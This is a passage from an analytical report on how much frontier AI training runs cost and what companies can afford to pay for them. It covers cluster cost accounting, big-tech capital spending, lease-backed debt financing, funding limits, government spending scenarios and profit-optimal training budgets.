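Developers behind the frontier spend far less. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that Hailuo 02, a 2025 model from the Chinese company MiniMax, cost about $18 million to train, with a range of $5 million to $51 million. This run was probably the largest item in MiniMax's training budget for the year.

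The gigawatt, a measure of electrical power, is the natural unit for the clusters now under construction. Gemini Ultra's cluster needed about 0.035 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion upfront and another $0.9 billion a year to operate.

The Epoch AI model behind these figures also converts the purchase into a yearly cost. It multiplies the price of each asset by a capital recovery factor, the fixed yearly payment that would repay one dollar over the asset's life with a return to investors. The factor is 0.24 for servers and 0.13 for buildings, which last longer. Including running costs, the data centre costs about $8.5 billion a year. A three-month run using the whole data centre would cost $2.1 billion, an eighteenth of the upfront price. If the servers last only three years, the yearly cost rises to $13 billion and the cost of the run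 to $3.3 billion. If they last seven, the figures are $7 billion and $1.8 billion. The upfront cost is $38 billion in every case, so it is easier to estimate before anyone knows how long the chips will stay useful.

### Final runs and everything before them

Before a large run, a developer tests ideas at smaller scale, generates artificial training data and trains models it never releases. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the total compute for developing a model is 1.2 to 4 times that of its final run, with a median of 2.2. The low end comes from GPT-3, whose published smaller versions alone add 14%. OPT-175B's developers put their total at about twice the cost of the largest run. For GPT-4, including this development work raises the amortised hardware cost from roughly $40 million to $90 million.

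Company-wide figures give a much higher multiple. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. Denain and Wu put the final runs of its released models at 9.6% of that, or about $480 million, most of it for GPT-4.5. They also found that final runs were a minority of spending at two Chinese developers that had to disclose their spending when they listed on the stock exchange, making up 22.6% of $141 million at MiniMax and 12.3% of $216 million at Z.ai.

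OpenAI's percentage depends on Epoch AI's guess about the company's accounts. Investor documents seen by reporters listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI took that to mean two years and doubled the $1 billion, which brought the total to $5 billion. Without the doubling, final runs would be 12% of the total. Part of the $5 billion was also a projection, because the documents date from September 2024.

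A multiple of two and a multiple of ten can both be right because they count different work. The lower one covers work towards a particular model, while the higher one covers all the company's research, including work on models that came later or were never released. GPT-4.5's programme cost about $0.9 billion in compute on the narrow count and about $4 billion including a share of all OpenAI's research. No accounting rule determines how to divide an experiment's cost among models. A forecaster who wants a programme cost should choose one convention and keep to it, or use the company's yearly total.

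These shares also allow a rough estimate for 2026. OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute for the year, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. If it divided the money as it did in 2024, about $3.5 billion would go to final training runs. Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on training, research and internal use in the first half of the year. Applying the shares for OpenAI and MiniMax to that amount gives $0.6 billion to $1.3 billion for final runs. Each of these estimates covers all the models a company trained in the period, so the largest single run cost less. The shares may well have changed by 2026, and we can't check this from the company totals.

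### When one model takes many runs

The measures so far assume that a model has one identifiable final run, which was a fair description of GPT-3. Developers now usually train a base model on a large body of text and then continue with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring system rates the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. They may repeat this several times and release each result under its own name.

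Epoch AI presumes that OpenAI's o1 and o3, for example, started from GPT-4o or a smaller version of it, and puts their additional training at 1% to 30% of the base model's compute. For later updates of GPT-4o itself, the range is 1% to 100%. Whether o3 was cheap or expensive to train depends on whether the cost includes the base model's training.

Suppose a developer spends $400 million on a base model, $100 million on reinforcement learning and $50 million on each of three updates. The largest run cost $400 million and the latest update cost $50 million, but the model customers now use cost $650 million to train in total. Denain and Wu count the base model only once, and Cottier and colleagues leave out further-trained versions of models already on their list. Both choices prevent double counting in a total, but neither gives the full cost of training one product.

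Reinforcement learning also weakens the link between dollars and FLOP. Most of it consists of running the model to produce attempts, which leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle. Denain and Wu assume that ordinary training uses 15% to 35% of a chip's top speed. For reinforcement learning, they give 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. Based on the middles of those ranges, a FLOP of reinforcement learning costs between two and seven times as much as one of ordinary training. A developer that moves its budget towards reinforcement learning could spend more on a model while using less compute.

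Epoch AI reports that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, breaking OpenAI's pattern of a hundredfold increase with each generation, though Epoch expects larger runs to return. If a ceiling applies only to one continuous computation, a company can spend more than that on a single model by splitting its training into several runs.

### Matching the cost to the question

Cottier and colleagues recommend amortised cost for studying the economics of training and deploying models over a long period, and upfront cost for judging financial risk and the barrier to entry. A forecaster of spending ceilings can use the two measures in much the same way.

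To judge whether a company can afford a training run, a forecaster should use the upfront cost of the cluster, because the cluster has to exist before the run begins and its sellers must be paid whether or not the model turns out well. When a developer rents the cluster, the owner bears that upfront cost. Microsoft owned the data centres that OpenAI used in 2024, so Microsoft had to finance the hardware, while OpenAI only had to pay rent. The upfront cost should therefore be compared with the resources of whoever is buying the cluster.

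The programme cost is the right measure of what a company would be willing to pay to develop a model, because the expected income has to cover experiments and salaries as well as the final run. If the whole programme will cost $4 billion, including $500 million for the final run, and the company expects the model to earn $3 billion, it shouldn't start. But if it has already spent the other $3.5 billion, the final run is worth doing, since the company expects to earn $3 billion by spending another $500 million. Counting only the cost of the final run would make the model look profitable in both cases. The programme cost should include the cluster's amortised cost rather than its full purchase price, because the company can keep using the cluster for other work.

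Amortised cost is also the right figure to use when converting a budget into FLOP. Rental prices are a useful check on it, particularly for developers that rent compute.

The choice between amortised and upfront cost matters most when the ceiling is a year's revenue. Suppose a company takes in $100 billion a year and a forecaster allows the amortised cost of one three-month run to reach that amount. If the cluster's upfront cost is ten times the run's amortised cost, the company needs a $1 trillion cluster, which is ten years of its revenue. If the $100 billion limits the upfront cost instead, the largest three-month run has an amortised cost of about $10 billion.

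## What a company can pay: its own funds and outside capital

The third premise of the revenue argument is that a company cannot spend more than one year's revenue on a single run. This limit is too high for the largest technology companies, because most of their revenue is already committed to other uses. It may be too low for AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, since investors and lenders have offered them several times their yearly revenue. The relevant cost in both cases is the upfront cost of the cluster.

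### Where a large company's revenue goes

In 2017, Alphabet's research budget was 15% of its revenue and its operating cash flow was 33%. Without outside money, the company could have put at most about 48% of a year's revenue into one project, and only by cancelling all its other research and leaving nothing for data centres, offices or other purchases.

Large technology companies have since raised their investment enormously. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, tracks the capital expenditure that four of them plan for 2026:

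| Company | Plan in January ($ billion) | Plan in October ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | at least 140 (estimate) | 170 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Total | at least 640 | 720–740 |

The October total is close to the $725 billion that Tom's Hardware counted after the first-quarter results.

These sums are large even relative to the companies' revenue. Alphabet's revenue was $127.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026), or about $510 billion a year at that rate. Its planned capital expenditure is 39% of that annual figure. Microsoft's capital expenditure in the same quarter was $45.2 billion, 49% of its $92.3 billion revenue, according to figures in ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*. It still had $18.6 billion of free cash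 flow.

Amazon plans to spend more than its business generates. The Next Web reports that its operating cash flow rose 30% from a year earlier to $148.5 billion in the twelve months to March 2026. Another 30% increase would bring it to $193 billion, still $27 billion less than the planned capital expenditure.

Epoch AI fitted trends to the accounts of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Capital expenditure grew by about 70% a year and operating cash flow by 23%. If those trends continued, the five companies' combined free cash flow would reach zero around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle had already passed that point and Amazon was passing it. Alphabet would reach it in early 2027, Meta in the third quarter of 2027 and Microsoft in the third quarter of 2028.

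Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative sooner than the trend line implied. It was negative in both the second and third quarters of 2026, and was −$9.1 billion in the third. Operating cash flow varies with the season, so two quarters don't prove the trend line wrong. But they show that Alphabet's business no longer generates enough cash to cover its capital spending, although the company remains very profitable.

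In the third quarter Alphabet borrowed $28.7 billion and sold $12.4 billion of new shares, more than four times what it needed to cover the shortfall. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* puts Alphabet's recent share sales at $85 billion, though that may include shares it has yet to sell.

Raising a whole year's revenue for one cluster would be far harder. Even if Alphabet put its entire 2026 capital expenditure of about $200 billion into a single project, it would need another $310 billion to match its revenue, or about seven and a half times what it raised from outside in the third quarter. Investors were already uneasy about its spending. The day after the third-quarter results, Alphabet's shares fell by a record amount and the company lost nearly $500 billion of market value, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides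 with slowing growth* (2026). A lower share price means that the company has to sell a larger stake for each dollar it raises by issuing shares.

### Other uses of the same chips

A company's capital expenditure is also much larger than its spending on AI training. S&P Global (2026) reports that Alphabet told investors about 60% of its planned 2026 capital expenditure would go to servers and the rest to data centres and networking equipment. Most of those servers will do work other than training Google's next model.

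Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to Google Cloud, which rents computers to other companies and sells business versions of the Gemini models. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, shares the other half with uses such as recommending videos. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) guesses that DeepMind's work, including serving Gemini to business customers, takes slightly under half of Google's total. Google was operating the equivalent of about 4 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind had between 1 million and 2.5 million of them, so its share could have been anywhere from 25% to 63%.

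By a rough calculation, Alphabet would have only 6% to 16% of its revenue for training, research and internal use at DeepMind. If DeepMind gets 25% to 63% of the $200 billion that Alphabet plans to invest, it will have $50 billion to $125 billion. Anthropic devotes at least 66% of its computing bill to these uses, and the same share would give DeepMind $33 billion to $83 billion for them. That money would have to cover every experiment and every model, and Alphabet would spread it over many sites.

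The calculation assumes that Google divides new hardware the same way as its existing hardware, which it need not do. Chips are easy to reassign, so Google could borrow capacity from its cloud business for one very large run. But Google Cloud had sales of $30.7 billion and an operating profit of $11.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Any run that displaced a large part of that business would cost Google billions in lost sales, and some customers would not come back.

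Meta has a similar problem. It used about half of its AI compute in mid-2025, by outside estimates, for the systems that choose posts and advertisements. Advertising revenue pays for the other half. Meta has since moved towards frontier AI and begun to rent capacity from Google, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave. Alphabet is also renting capacity, and warned investors that this capacity, which costs more than its own, would reduce its profit margin in the third quarter.

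### Paying over several years

A training run lasts months, but a company can take years to pay for the cluster. If its revenue is flat and it sets aside 20% each year, it will have a full year's revenue to spend after five years.

The company gets less for its money if it buys chips over several years, because chips lose value. Under the hardware trend that Cottier and colleagues use, a chip keeps about 72% of its value after one year and 28% after four. If a company bought chips in five equal yearly instalments, its cluster would be worth 58% of what it had paid by the day of the last purchase. It would do better to spend the early money on land, buildings and power, which last longer, and buy the chips at the end. Either way, several years' revenue can legitimately count towards one run, so the one-year limit is a convention about how long the company has to find the money.

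Developers also commit to spending far more than their annual revenue. By the end of September 2026, Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). That was about 25 times its revenue over the previous twelve months, which was roughly $35 billion.

No single training run will cost $895 billion, because the commitments cover many years, many sites and all the computing needed to serve customers. Anthropic may also be unable to keep all of these promises, so they are rather weak evidence of what it can afford, though they are good evidence of what suppliers will agree to. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) calculates that Anthropic's annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the spending. If demand for its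 coding tools is close to saturation, the company could struggle to pay.

### Borrowing against a lease

A company with small revenue can still get a large cluster if someone else buys the hardware and the company promises to rent it. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes one such case. In November 2025, Anthropic announced a $50 billion investment in American computing infrastructure when its revenue run rate was less than $9 billion. Lenders have since committed nearly $50 billion of debt to the project, much of it before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply in 2026.

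About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems. The arrangement works as follows:

1. Anthropic agrees to lease the systems for five years.
2. A company set up for this one deal, called a special purpose vehicle, borrows the money from investors led by funds that Apollo, an investment firm, manages.
3. The vehicle buys the systems in about sixteen stages and leases them to Anthropic.
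4. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and repay the debt.
5. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders have a claim on the hardware. Broadcom, which benefits commercially when more TPU systems go into use, covers part of any remaining loss, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion.

The interest rates give some idea of how much Broadcom's promise is worth.

| Part of the debt | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's support |
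|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

The B lenders, who had no guarantee, wanted 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 lenders, which would come to $660 million a year on $24 billion. That difference overstates the value of the guarantee, because the B lenders are also repaid last. Still, some investors lent $4.5 billion backed only by Anthropic's payments and second-hand chips.

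The other $15.2 billion pays for five data centres with a combined capacity of 1.43 gigawatts. For each site, a separate company borrows the money, builds the data centre and rents it to Fluidstack, a cloud company that supplies the capacity to Anthropic. Google protects the lenders against part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying. The debt for one of the sites, Lake Mariner, has an interest rate of 7.75% even with Google's support, which suggests that lenders still see real risks.

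Repaying $34.5 billion in equal instalments over five years at about 6% interest would take $8.2 billion a year. That is almost all of Anthropic's revenue run rate when it announced the plan and well above the $4.59 billion in revenue it booked for 2025, so the lenders were plainly relying on revenue the company did not yet have.

Whether this deal breaks the one-year limit depends on how the forecaster counts its cost. A run that used all the TPU systems would have an upfront cost of $34.5 billion, seven and a half times Anthropic's booked revenue for 2025. On an amortised basis, three months of the lease would cost about $2 billion, less than half of that revenue. The hardware also arrives gradually, with about $24 billion of it due by summer 2027. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third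 quarter of 2026 alone. By the time a run could use all the systems, their full price may well be less than a year's revenue. A forecaster who applies a revenue ceiling to such a deal should therefore use the revenue expected at the date of the run, because revenue at the announcement is far too low.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. The case supports that conclusion for deals of around $50 billion, but it is less clear that the method works at ten times the size. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone, another investment firm, want to finance more than 20 gigawatts for AI developers through 2028. At the price of the first deal, 20 gigawatts would require up to $690 billion of debt, and Broadcom or a similar company would have to guarantee up to $580 billion. At some point the guarantor's own credit becomes the limit. The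 market also has little experience with AI developers missing payments.

### Sharing and renting

Renting existing capacity needs even less capital. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. That maximum is more than three times Anthropic's booked revenue for 2025 and, according to Epoch AI, more than it spent on compute that year. Three months' rent would be up to $3.75 billion.

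The owners of data centres also share costs. FactSet expects large technology companies to keep using leases and joint ventures. In a joint venture, several partners own a data centre through a separate company, whose debts do not appear on the partners' own balance sheets. A training run in a jointly owned data centre could cost more upfront than any one partner would want to pay.

A developer with enough money can outbid other customers for existing computing capacity, but only while those customers still use a large share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and their compute grew a third faster than the world's, they would have about 80% of it within five years. After that, they could get more compute only by paying for new chips and data centres.

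### OpenAI's spending and funding

OpenAI is the clearest case of a developer that spends more than it earns. Its computing bill alone has exceeded its revenue for several years.

| Year | Revenue ($ billion) | Compute spending ($ billion) | Compute per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.7 | at least 5 | at least $1.35 |
| 2025 | 13.1 | 16 | $1.22 |
| 2026 | 35 (expected) | 50 (planned) | $1.43 |

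These numbers vary widely in quality. The 2024 and 2025 revenue figures come from TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) and are full-year totals, not run rates. The 2024 compute figure is Epoch AI's estimate for research and development only, so it excludes the cost of serving users. The $16 billion for 2025 comes from media reports. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave the $50 billion figure for 2026 in testimony, and it is the only one in the table that a named company officer has stated on the record. He described it as triple the 2025 amount, which implies about $16.7 billion for 2025, consistent with the media reports.

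The expected revenue for 2026 comes from unnamed people familiar with OpenAI's finances (Dina, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, 2026). The same people told The Information that the company would spend $45 billion more cash in 2026 than it took in, roughly 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027 (*OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year*, 2026). OpenAI did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about the report. If the figures are right, OpenAI will pay out about $80 billion in 2026, more than half of it from investors.

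In 2025, OpenAI's total costs were $34 billion against revenue of $13 billion, according to a Financial Times report that Stan (2026) describes in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*. But it used up only $8 billion of cash, according to Tom's Hardware France's *OpenAI revoit ses chiffres à la hausse* (2026). Losses and cash burn can differ this much because some costs, such as paying staff in shares, use no cash. Share-based pay also explains why reports give two operating losses for the third quarter of 2026. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) gives $10.9 billion, while the Financial Times gives $13.5 billion with share-based pay included. Cash burn is the relevant figure for judging what OpenAI can pay.

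Investors have given OpenAI a large cash reserve. It held more than $100 billion at the end of September 2026, Tom's Hardware France reports, which is nearly three times the revenue it expects for the year. Anthropic held about $132 billion at the end of June and raised more than $100 billion when it went public in November. Together those sums are more than six times its revenue over the twelve months to September. On paper, both companies could therefore use money they have already raised to pay for a cluster that costs more than a year's revenue.

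Much of that money is already needed for other things. OpenAI's expected cash burn for 2027 would use up $40 billion of its reserve, and Anthropic has $895 billion of commitments to meet. Neither company spends close to a year's revenue on one run. On the rough estimate given earlier, all of OpenAI's final training runs in 2026 cost about $3.5 billion, a tenth of its revenue. A single run with an amortised cost of $35 billion would use 70% of OpenAI's compute for the year, so the company would have to abandon most of its other research, turn away users, or both.

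OpenAI's plans also depend on investors' continued support. In February 2026 it told investors it would spend around $600 billion on compute, and by July the figure was $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). The July presentation projected that the company would use up $278 billion of cash from 2026 to 2030. If the compute plan covers the same years, outside capital has to pay for the equivalent of about a third of it, and customers have to pay for the rest.

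Outside money has become harder for OpenAI to get. It set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, then cut the target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. According to the Financial Times, it had raised only about $15 billion by early December and had extended the deadline. Loans are also costly for OpenAI because none of the main credit agencies has rated it. Anthropic raised more than five times OpenAI's target in a single sale a few weeks earlier, so investors had money for AI but were less willing to give it to OpenAI at the price it wanted, given the returns they expected.

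### How much capital there is to raise

Even if investors remain willing to invest, they might run out of money. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* (Heninger, 2025), a study from the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars Program, tested this by projecting forward the growth in capital raised by three AI companies. By September 2025, OpenAI had raised about $62 billion, including $30 billion due by the end of the year. Anthropic had raised $30 billion and xAI $22 billion. The totals were growing by a factor of 2.2 a year for OpenAI, 3.5 for Anthropic and 3.3 for xAI.

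Heninger compared the projected totals with some of the world's large pools of money. The table adds up his projections for the three companies.

| Date | Capital received, if trends continue | Size of the pool |
|---|---|---|
| July 2027 | $780 billion | US venture capital: $1.2 trillion |
| July 2030 | $23 trillion | Sovereign wealth funds: $14.3 trillion; US bond market: $58.2 trillion; US stock market: $62.2 trillion |
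| July 2033 | $864 trillion | All the world's wealth: about $500 trillion |

Venture capital is money that specialised funds invest in young companies, and sovereign wealth funds are state-owned investment funds. The last row shows that the trend has to end before 2033 unless AI creates an enormous amount of new wealth. It is not a forecast, and Heninger himself called the extrapolation reckless.

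The key assumption is that the companies spend capital about as fast as they receive it, so a shortage of capital would quickly become a shortage of compute. But by late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had each built up reserves of more than $100 billion, which weakens this assumption because they could keep spending for some time after investors stopped funding them. The capital they raise also pays for everything else they do, so the pools of capital would run out long before a single run cost as much as the pools contain.

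The comparison also does not show how much of each pool could move into AI, and Heninger says he did not try to estimate it. Most of the money in the bond market already finances something else, so investors would have to sell those holdings or put in new savings. The full size of a pool therefore overstates what a company could raise from it. But the pools can grow, and a company that exhausts one can turn to another. Anthropic's sale of shares drew on the stock market, which is about fifty times as large as US venture capital.

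Anthropic has raised money faster than the trend. Dividing its projected $270 billion for July 2027 by 3.5 gives $77 billion for July 2026, but it had $132 billion in cash and investments at that point, much of it from investors. After its sale of shares, it probably had about twice as much as the trend implied. OpenAI's unfinished funding round suggests that it is raising money more slowly than the trend. Two companies are limited evidence, but they suggest that investors' opinion of a particular developer will limit its funding well before the world runs short of capital.

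The dates also depend on the growth rate. If all three companies' capital grew only at OpenAI's rate of 2.2 times a year after July 2027, the total in July 2030 would be $8.3 trillion instead of $23 trillion. The lower total would be a little over half of what sovereign wealth funds hold.

### A government as the payer

A government can raise money through taxes and borrowing, so customer revenue doesn't limit its spending. Berg and Ho estimate what the United States could buy if it treated AI as a national project. Matching the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP would mean spending about $122 billion a year today, and matching the Apollo programme's would mean about $244 billion.

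Their estimate of 1.2×10²⁹ FLOP for the training run assumes that the government spends the larger sum, $244 billion a year, for three years, with 80% going to hardware. Chips improve by a factor of 1.3 a year, so the three purchases together provide 3.99 times the computing power of the first year's purchase. Each dollar of hardware in the first year provides 2.2×10¹⁰ operations a second, or twice that when the chips calculate with less precise numbers. The cluster runs for 100 days at 40% of its top speed. Spending at the Manhattan Project's share would buy half as much computing, or about 6×10²⁸ FLOP.

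Berg and Ho checked the result against Nvidia's sales. If the sales trend continued and one project took over most of the chips in the United States, it would have the equivalent of about 27 million H100s by the end of 2027, enough for 3×10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. That is roughly the same as the estimate from the budget. The cluster would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. Building the power plants might cost only $8 billion, so finding the sites and connecting the power in time would be harder than paying for it. The government could use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets it put its own orders first.

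Company spending has grown so fast that a government budget of $244 billion a year for three years no longer looks exceptional. The total, $732 billion, is about what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend in 2026 alone. Amazon plans to spend 90% of the government's yearly amount. A government could put the money into one project more easily than any company could. Berg and Ho estimate that combining existing resources under one organisation would give the largest project four to five times as much compute, even with no extra electricity.

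The estimate assumes political support and leaves out the effect of the government's purchases on chip prices. If the government bid against the technology companies for the same chips, both would pay more, and the $732 billion would buy less than estimated. If it took over the companies' chips instead, it would avoid the bidding but shut down services that the companies and their customers depend on.

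## What a training run is worth to the company that pays for it

A training run is worth at most the profit the company expects it to add or protect, however much money the company can raise. That profit may be far below or far above a year's revenue. A company with large sales and weak rivals might gain little from a better model, while a start-up with almost no sales might sensibly borrow to train one if it expects the model to attract customers.

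### A formula for the value of a run

The value of a run is its expected profit in each year of the model's life, discounted because later money is worth less than money today:

value = p × the sum, over years t = 1 to T, of (ΔR × m) / (1 + r)^t

- p is the probability that the run produces a model good enough to earn the money.
- ΔR is the yearly revenue the company would have with the model minus what it would have without it.
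- m is the margin, the share of that revenue left after the cost of serving customers.
- T is the model's useful life in years.
- r is the discount rate, the yearly return the company could get on a similar risk elsewhere.

ΔR, the term people most easily get wrong, is the company's revenue with the new model minus what its revenue would be without it, not its growth since last year. If a company would sell $100 billion a year with the new model and $60 billion without it, ΔR is $40 billion, even if sales last year were also $100 billion. The margin excludes the cost of training because the run's value has to be compared with that cost afterwards.

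### One company and three sources of value

Take a company with $100 billion of yearly revenue, and ignore discounting for now. A new model could benefit it in three ways.

| Source of value | Calculation | Value ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| New sales | $20 billion a year × 2 years × 50% margin | 20 |
| Protected sales | half of revenue, $50 billion a year × 3 years × 30% margin | 45 |
| A small chance of an enormous gain | 5% × $2 trillion | 100 |

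The total is $165 billion, or more than a year and a half of revenue. Only the protected sales depend directly on current revenue. If revenue doubled and nothing else changed, protected sales would rise to $90 billion and the other two rows would stay the same. A forecaster who uses current revenue to predict a company's spending is therefore assuming, in effect, that companies train new models mainly to keep their existing customers.

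The first two rows come to $65 billion, well within a year's revenue. The third is worth $100 billion, but its 5% chance is the least certain input because nobody has a record of past cases from which to estimate it. The row would be worth $20 billion if the true chance were 1% and $200 billion if it were 10%. At 1.75%, the three rows would total one year's revenue.

Discounting reduces the third row most if the gain is far away. At a discount rate of 15% a year, the new sales are worth $16 billion and the protected sales $34 billion. If the $2 trillion arrives after ten years, the third row falls to $25 billion and the total to $75 billion.

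The value is a limit on spending, not a recommended budget. If a $5 billion run would secure $60 billion of the first two rows, spending another $60 billion to secure the last $5 billion would make no sense. To find the right budget, a company needs to know how much more it would earn from a larger run.

### What GPT-5 earned

OpenAI's GPT-5 provides real values for most of the formula. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates that OpenAI took in about $6 billion between the model's release in August 2025 and when GPT-5.2 came out in December. Inference, or running a finished model for its users, cost about $4 billion, leaving a gross profit of roughly $2 billion, a margin of about 30%.

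OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development in the four months before GPT-5's release. To earn that back at $0.5 billion a month, GPT-5 would have needed ten months as OpenAI's top model, but it had four. Even a 45% margin, the high end of the estimate, would have brought in $2.7 billion over that time. After the salaries, marketing and administration for running the service, OpenAI had almost nothing left.

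The $6 billion is also too high for ΔR because it is all of OpenAI's revenue in those months, and some customers would have stayed if the company had offered only its older models. But the $5 billion paid for more than GPT-5. Sevilla and colleagues point out that the research also feeds into later models, and that even an unprofitable model attracts customers and helps a company raise money. The final run by itself was probably worth its cost, which was about $0.5 billion if it took the same tenth of the research budget as final runs did in 2024.

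Margins have since risen, at least at Anthropic. Dylan Patel, a semiconductor analyst, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the company's revenue had gone as high as $50 million per megawatt of computing capacity, against a cost of $10 million to $15 million, which is a margin of 70% to 80%. In Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, serving customers took only about 15% of revenue, which also suggests a high margin. At an 80% margin, GPT-5's $6 billion of sales would have yielded $4.8 billion, nearly enough to cover the research before its release.

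### The training budget that maximises profit

In *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, Hao and Merrill (2026) work out how much a company should spend on training to maximize profit. The company chooses three quantities: the size of the AI model, n, counted in adjustable numbers; the amount of training data, d, counted in tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes); and the number of tokens it sells, t.

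1. **Buyers.** Each buyer has a quality threshold and pays for the model only if its quality, q, reaches that threshold. The density of buyers with a threshold near q is proportional to 1/q^(1+γ). At γ = −1, buyers are spread evenly, so each equal step in quality attracts as many as the last. At γ = 0, each doubling of quality attracts the same number. The higher γ is, the faster the supply of new buyers dries up.
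2. **Price.** The price of a token is ω × f(q) − δ × t. Here f(q) reflects how many buyers' thresholds the model meets. It equals (1 − q^(−γ))/γ, or the natural logarithm of q when γ = 0. The constant ω converts this into dollars, and δ is how much the price must fall for the company to sell one more token.
3. **Quality.** Quality is the smaller of a × n^α and b × d^β, so a larger model is no better unless it also gets more data. Both exponents are about 0.3. Doubling the size and the data together raises quality by about 23%.
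4. **Cost.** Training costs 6nd/E dollars and inference costs 2nt/E, where E is the number of FLOP a dollar buys.

Profit is revenue minus both costs:

profit = t × (ω × f(q) − δ × t) − (6nd + 2nt)/E

The company first decides how many tokens to sell. It keeps selling until the revenue from one more token, allowing for the lower price on all the others, only just covers the cost of producing it. This gives t = (ω × f(q) − 2n/E) / 2δ. It then matches data to size so that it pays for no more of either than it can use, which makes d a fixed multiple of n, written ρn. Only the size of the model remains to be chosen:

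profit = (ω × f(an^α) − 2n/E)² / 4δ − 6ρn²/E

A larger model earns more because its quality is higher, but its training cost grows with the square of its size. Profit is highest at the size where the extra revenue from a slightly larger model equals the extra cost. There is no simple general formula for that size, so Hao and Merrill derive upper limits on how fast it can grow as computing gets cheaper.

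With α = 0.3, a tenfold fall in the price of compute raises the most profitable training budget by up to ten times at γ = 0 and up to about forty times at γ = −0.77. The budget can rise even though each FLOP costs less, because it becomes profitable to train a much larger model.

These limits are loose. Hao and Merrill suspect that the true growth is slower, and a rough calculation supports them. It assumes that γ is −0.77, the model is well past the lowest quality thresholds, and tokens sell for far more than they cost to produce. Making the model 1% larger and training it on 1% more data adds 2% to the training bill. Quality rises by 0.3%, which raises the price and the number of tokens sold by about 0.23% each, and revenue by 0.46%. The model is the right size when 2% of the training bill equals 0.46% of revenue, so training should cost about 23% of revenue.

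On that calculation, cheaper compute doesn't change the share of revenue spent on training. It increases the training budget only by increasing sales, and a tenfold fall in the price of compute roughly doubles both. The share is 30% at γ = −1, and at γ = 0 it shrinks as quality improves. For this imaginary company, revenue is a good guide to training costs, but the most profitable training budget is less than a third of revenue.

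### Comparing the model with actual spending

Hao and Merrill compare their limits with growth rates from Epoch AI. Each year, training compute has grown by a factor of 5, FLOP per dollar by 1.37 and algorithmic efficiency by 3. At γ = 0, the training budget could grow by at most a factor of 3 × 1.37 = 4.11 a year. They conclude that companies are increasing training too fast to maximise profit at γ = 0, and that fivefold growth would be consistent with maximising profit only if γ were about −0.77 or lower. That would require demand for quality to be close to the most favourable case they allow.

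However, the fivefold growth is in FLOP, while the limit of 4.11 applies to dollars. Dividing 5 by 1.37, the yearly growth in FLOP per dollar, gives spending growth of 3.65 times a year, which is within the limit. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) makes the same conversion with slightly faster hardware progress and gets 3.57. Cottier and colleagues estimate a lower rate, 2.4 times a year. So the comparison doesn't show that companies are overspending at γ = 0, but they still could be, because the most profitable budget may grow much more slowly than its upper limit.

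The limit is stricter if hardware stops improving, because only better algorithms then allow spending to grow. Spending can grow at most threefold a year at γ = 0 and a little under fivefold even at γ = −1. Continuing to increase compute fivefold a year would require spending to grow fivefold a year, which exceeds both limits.

A shortage of training data changes the result much more. If a company has only a fixed amount of data, D, the best model size is fixed too, because making the model larger would gain nothing. Cheaper compute then only makes the same run cheaper, so a tenfold fall in price cuts the training budget to a tenth. Doubling the data would roughly quadruple the budget. If today's largest runs are short of data in this sense, spending on them is growing too fast whatever the value of γ. Developers can produce some training data artificially, which makes it hard to tell how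 close they are to this case.

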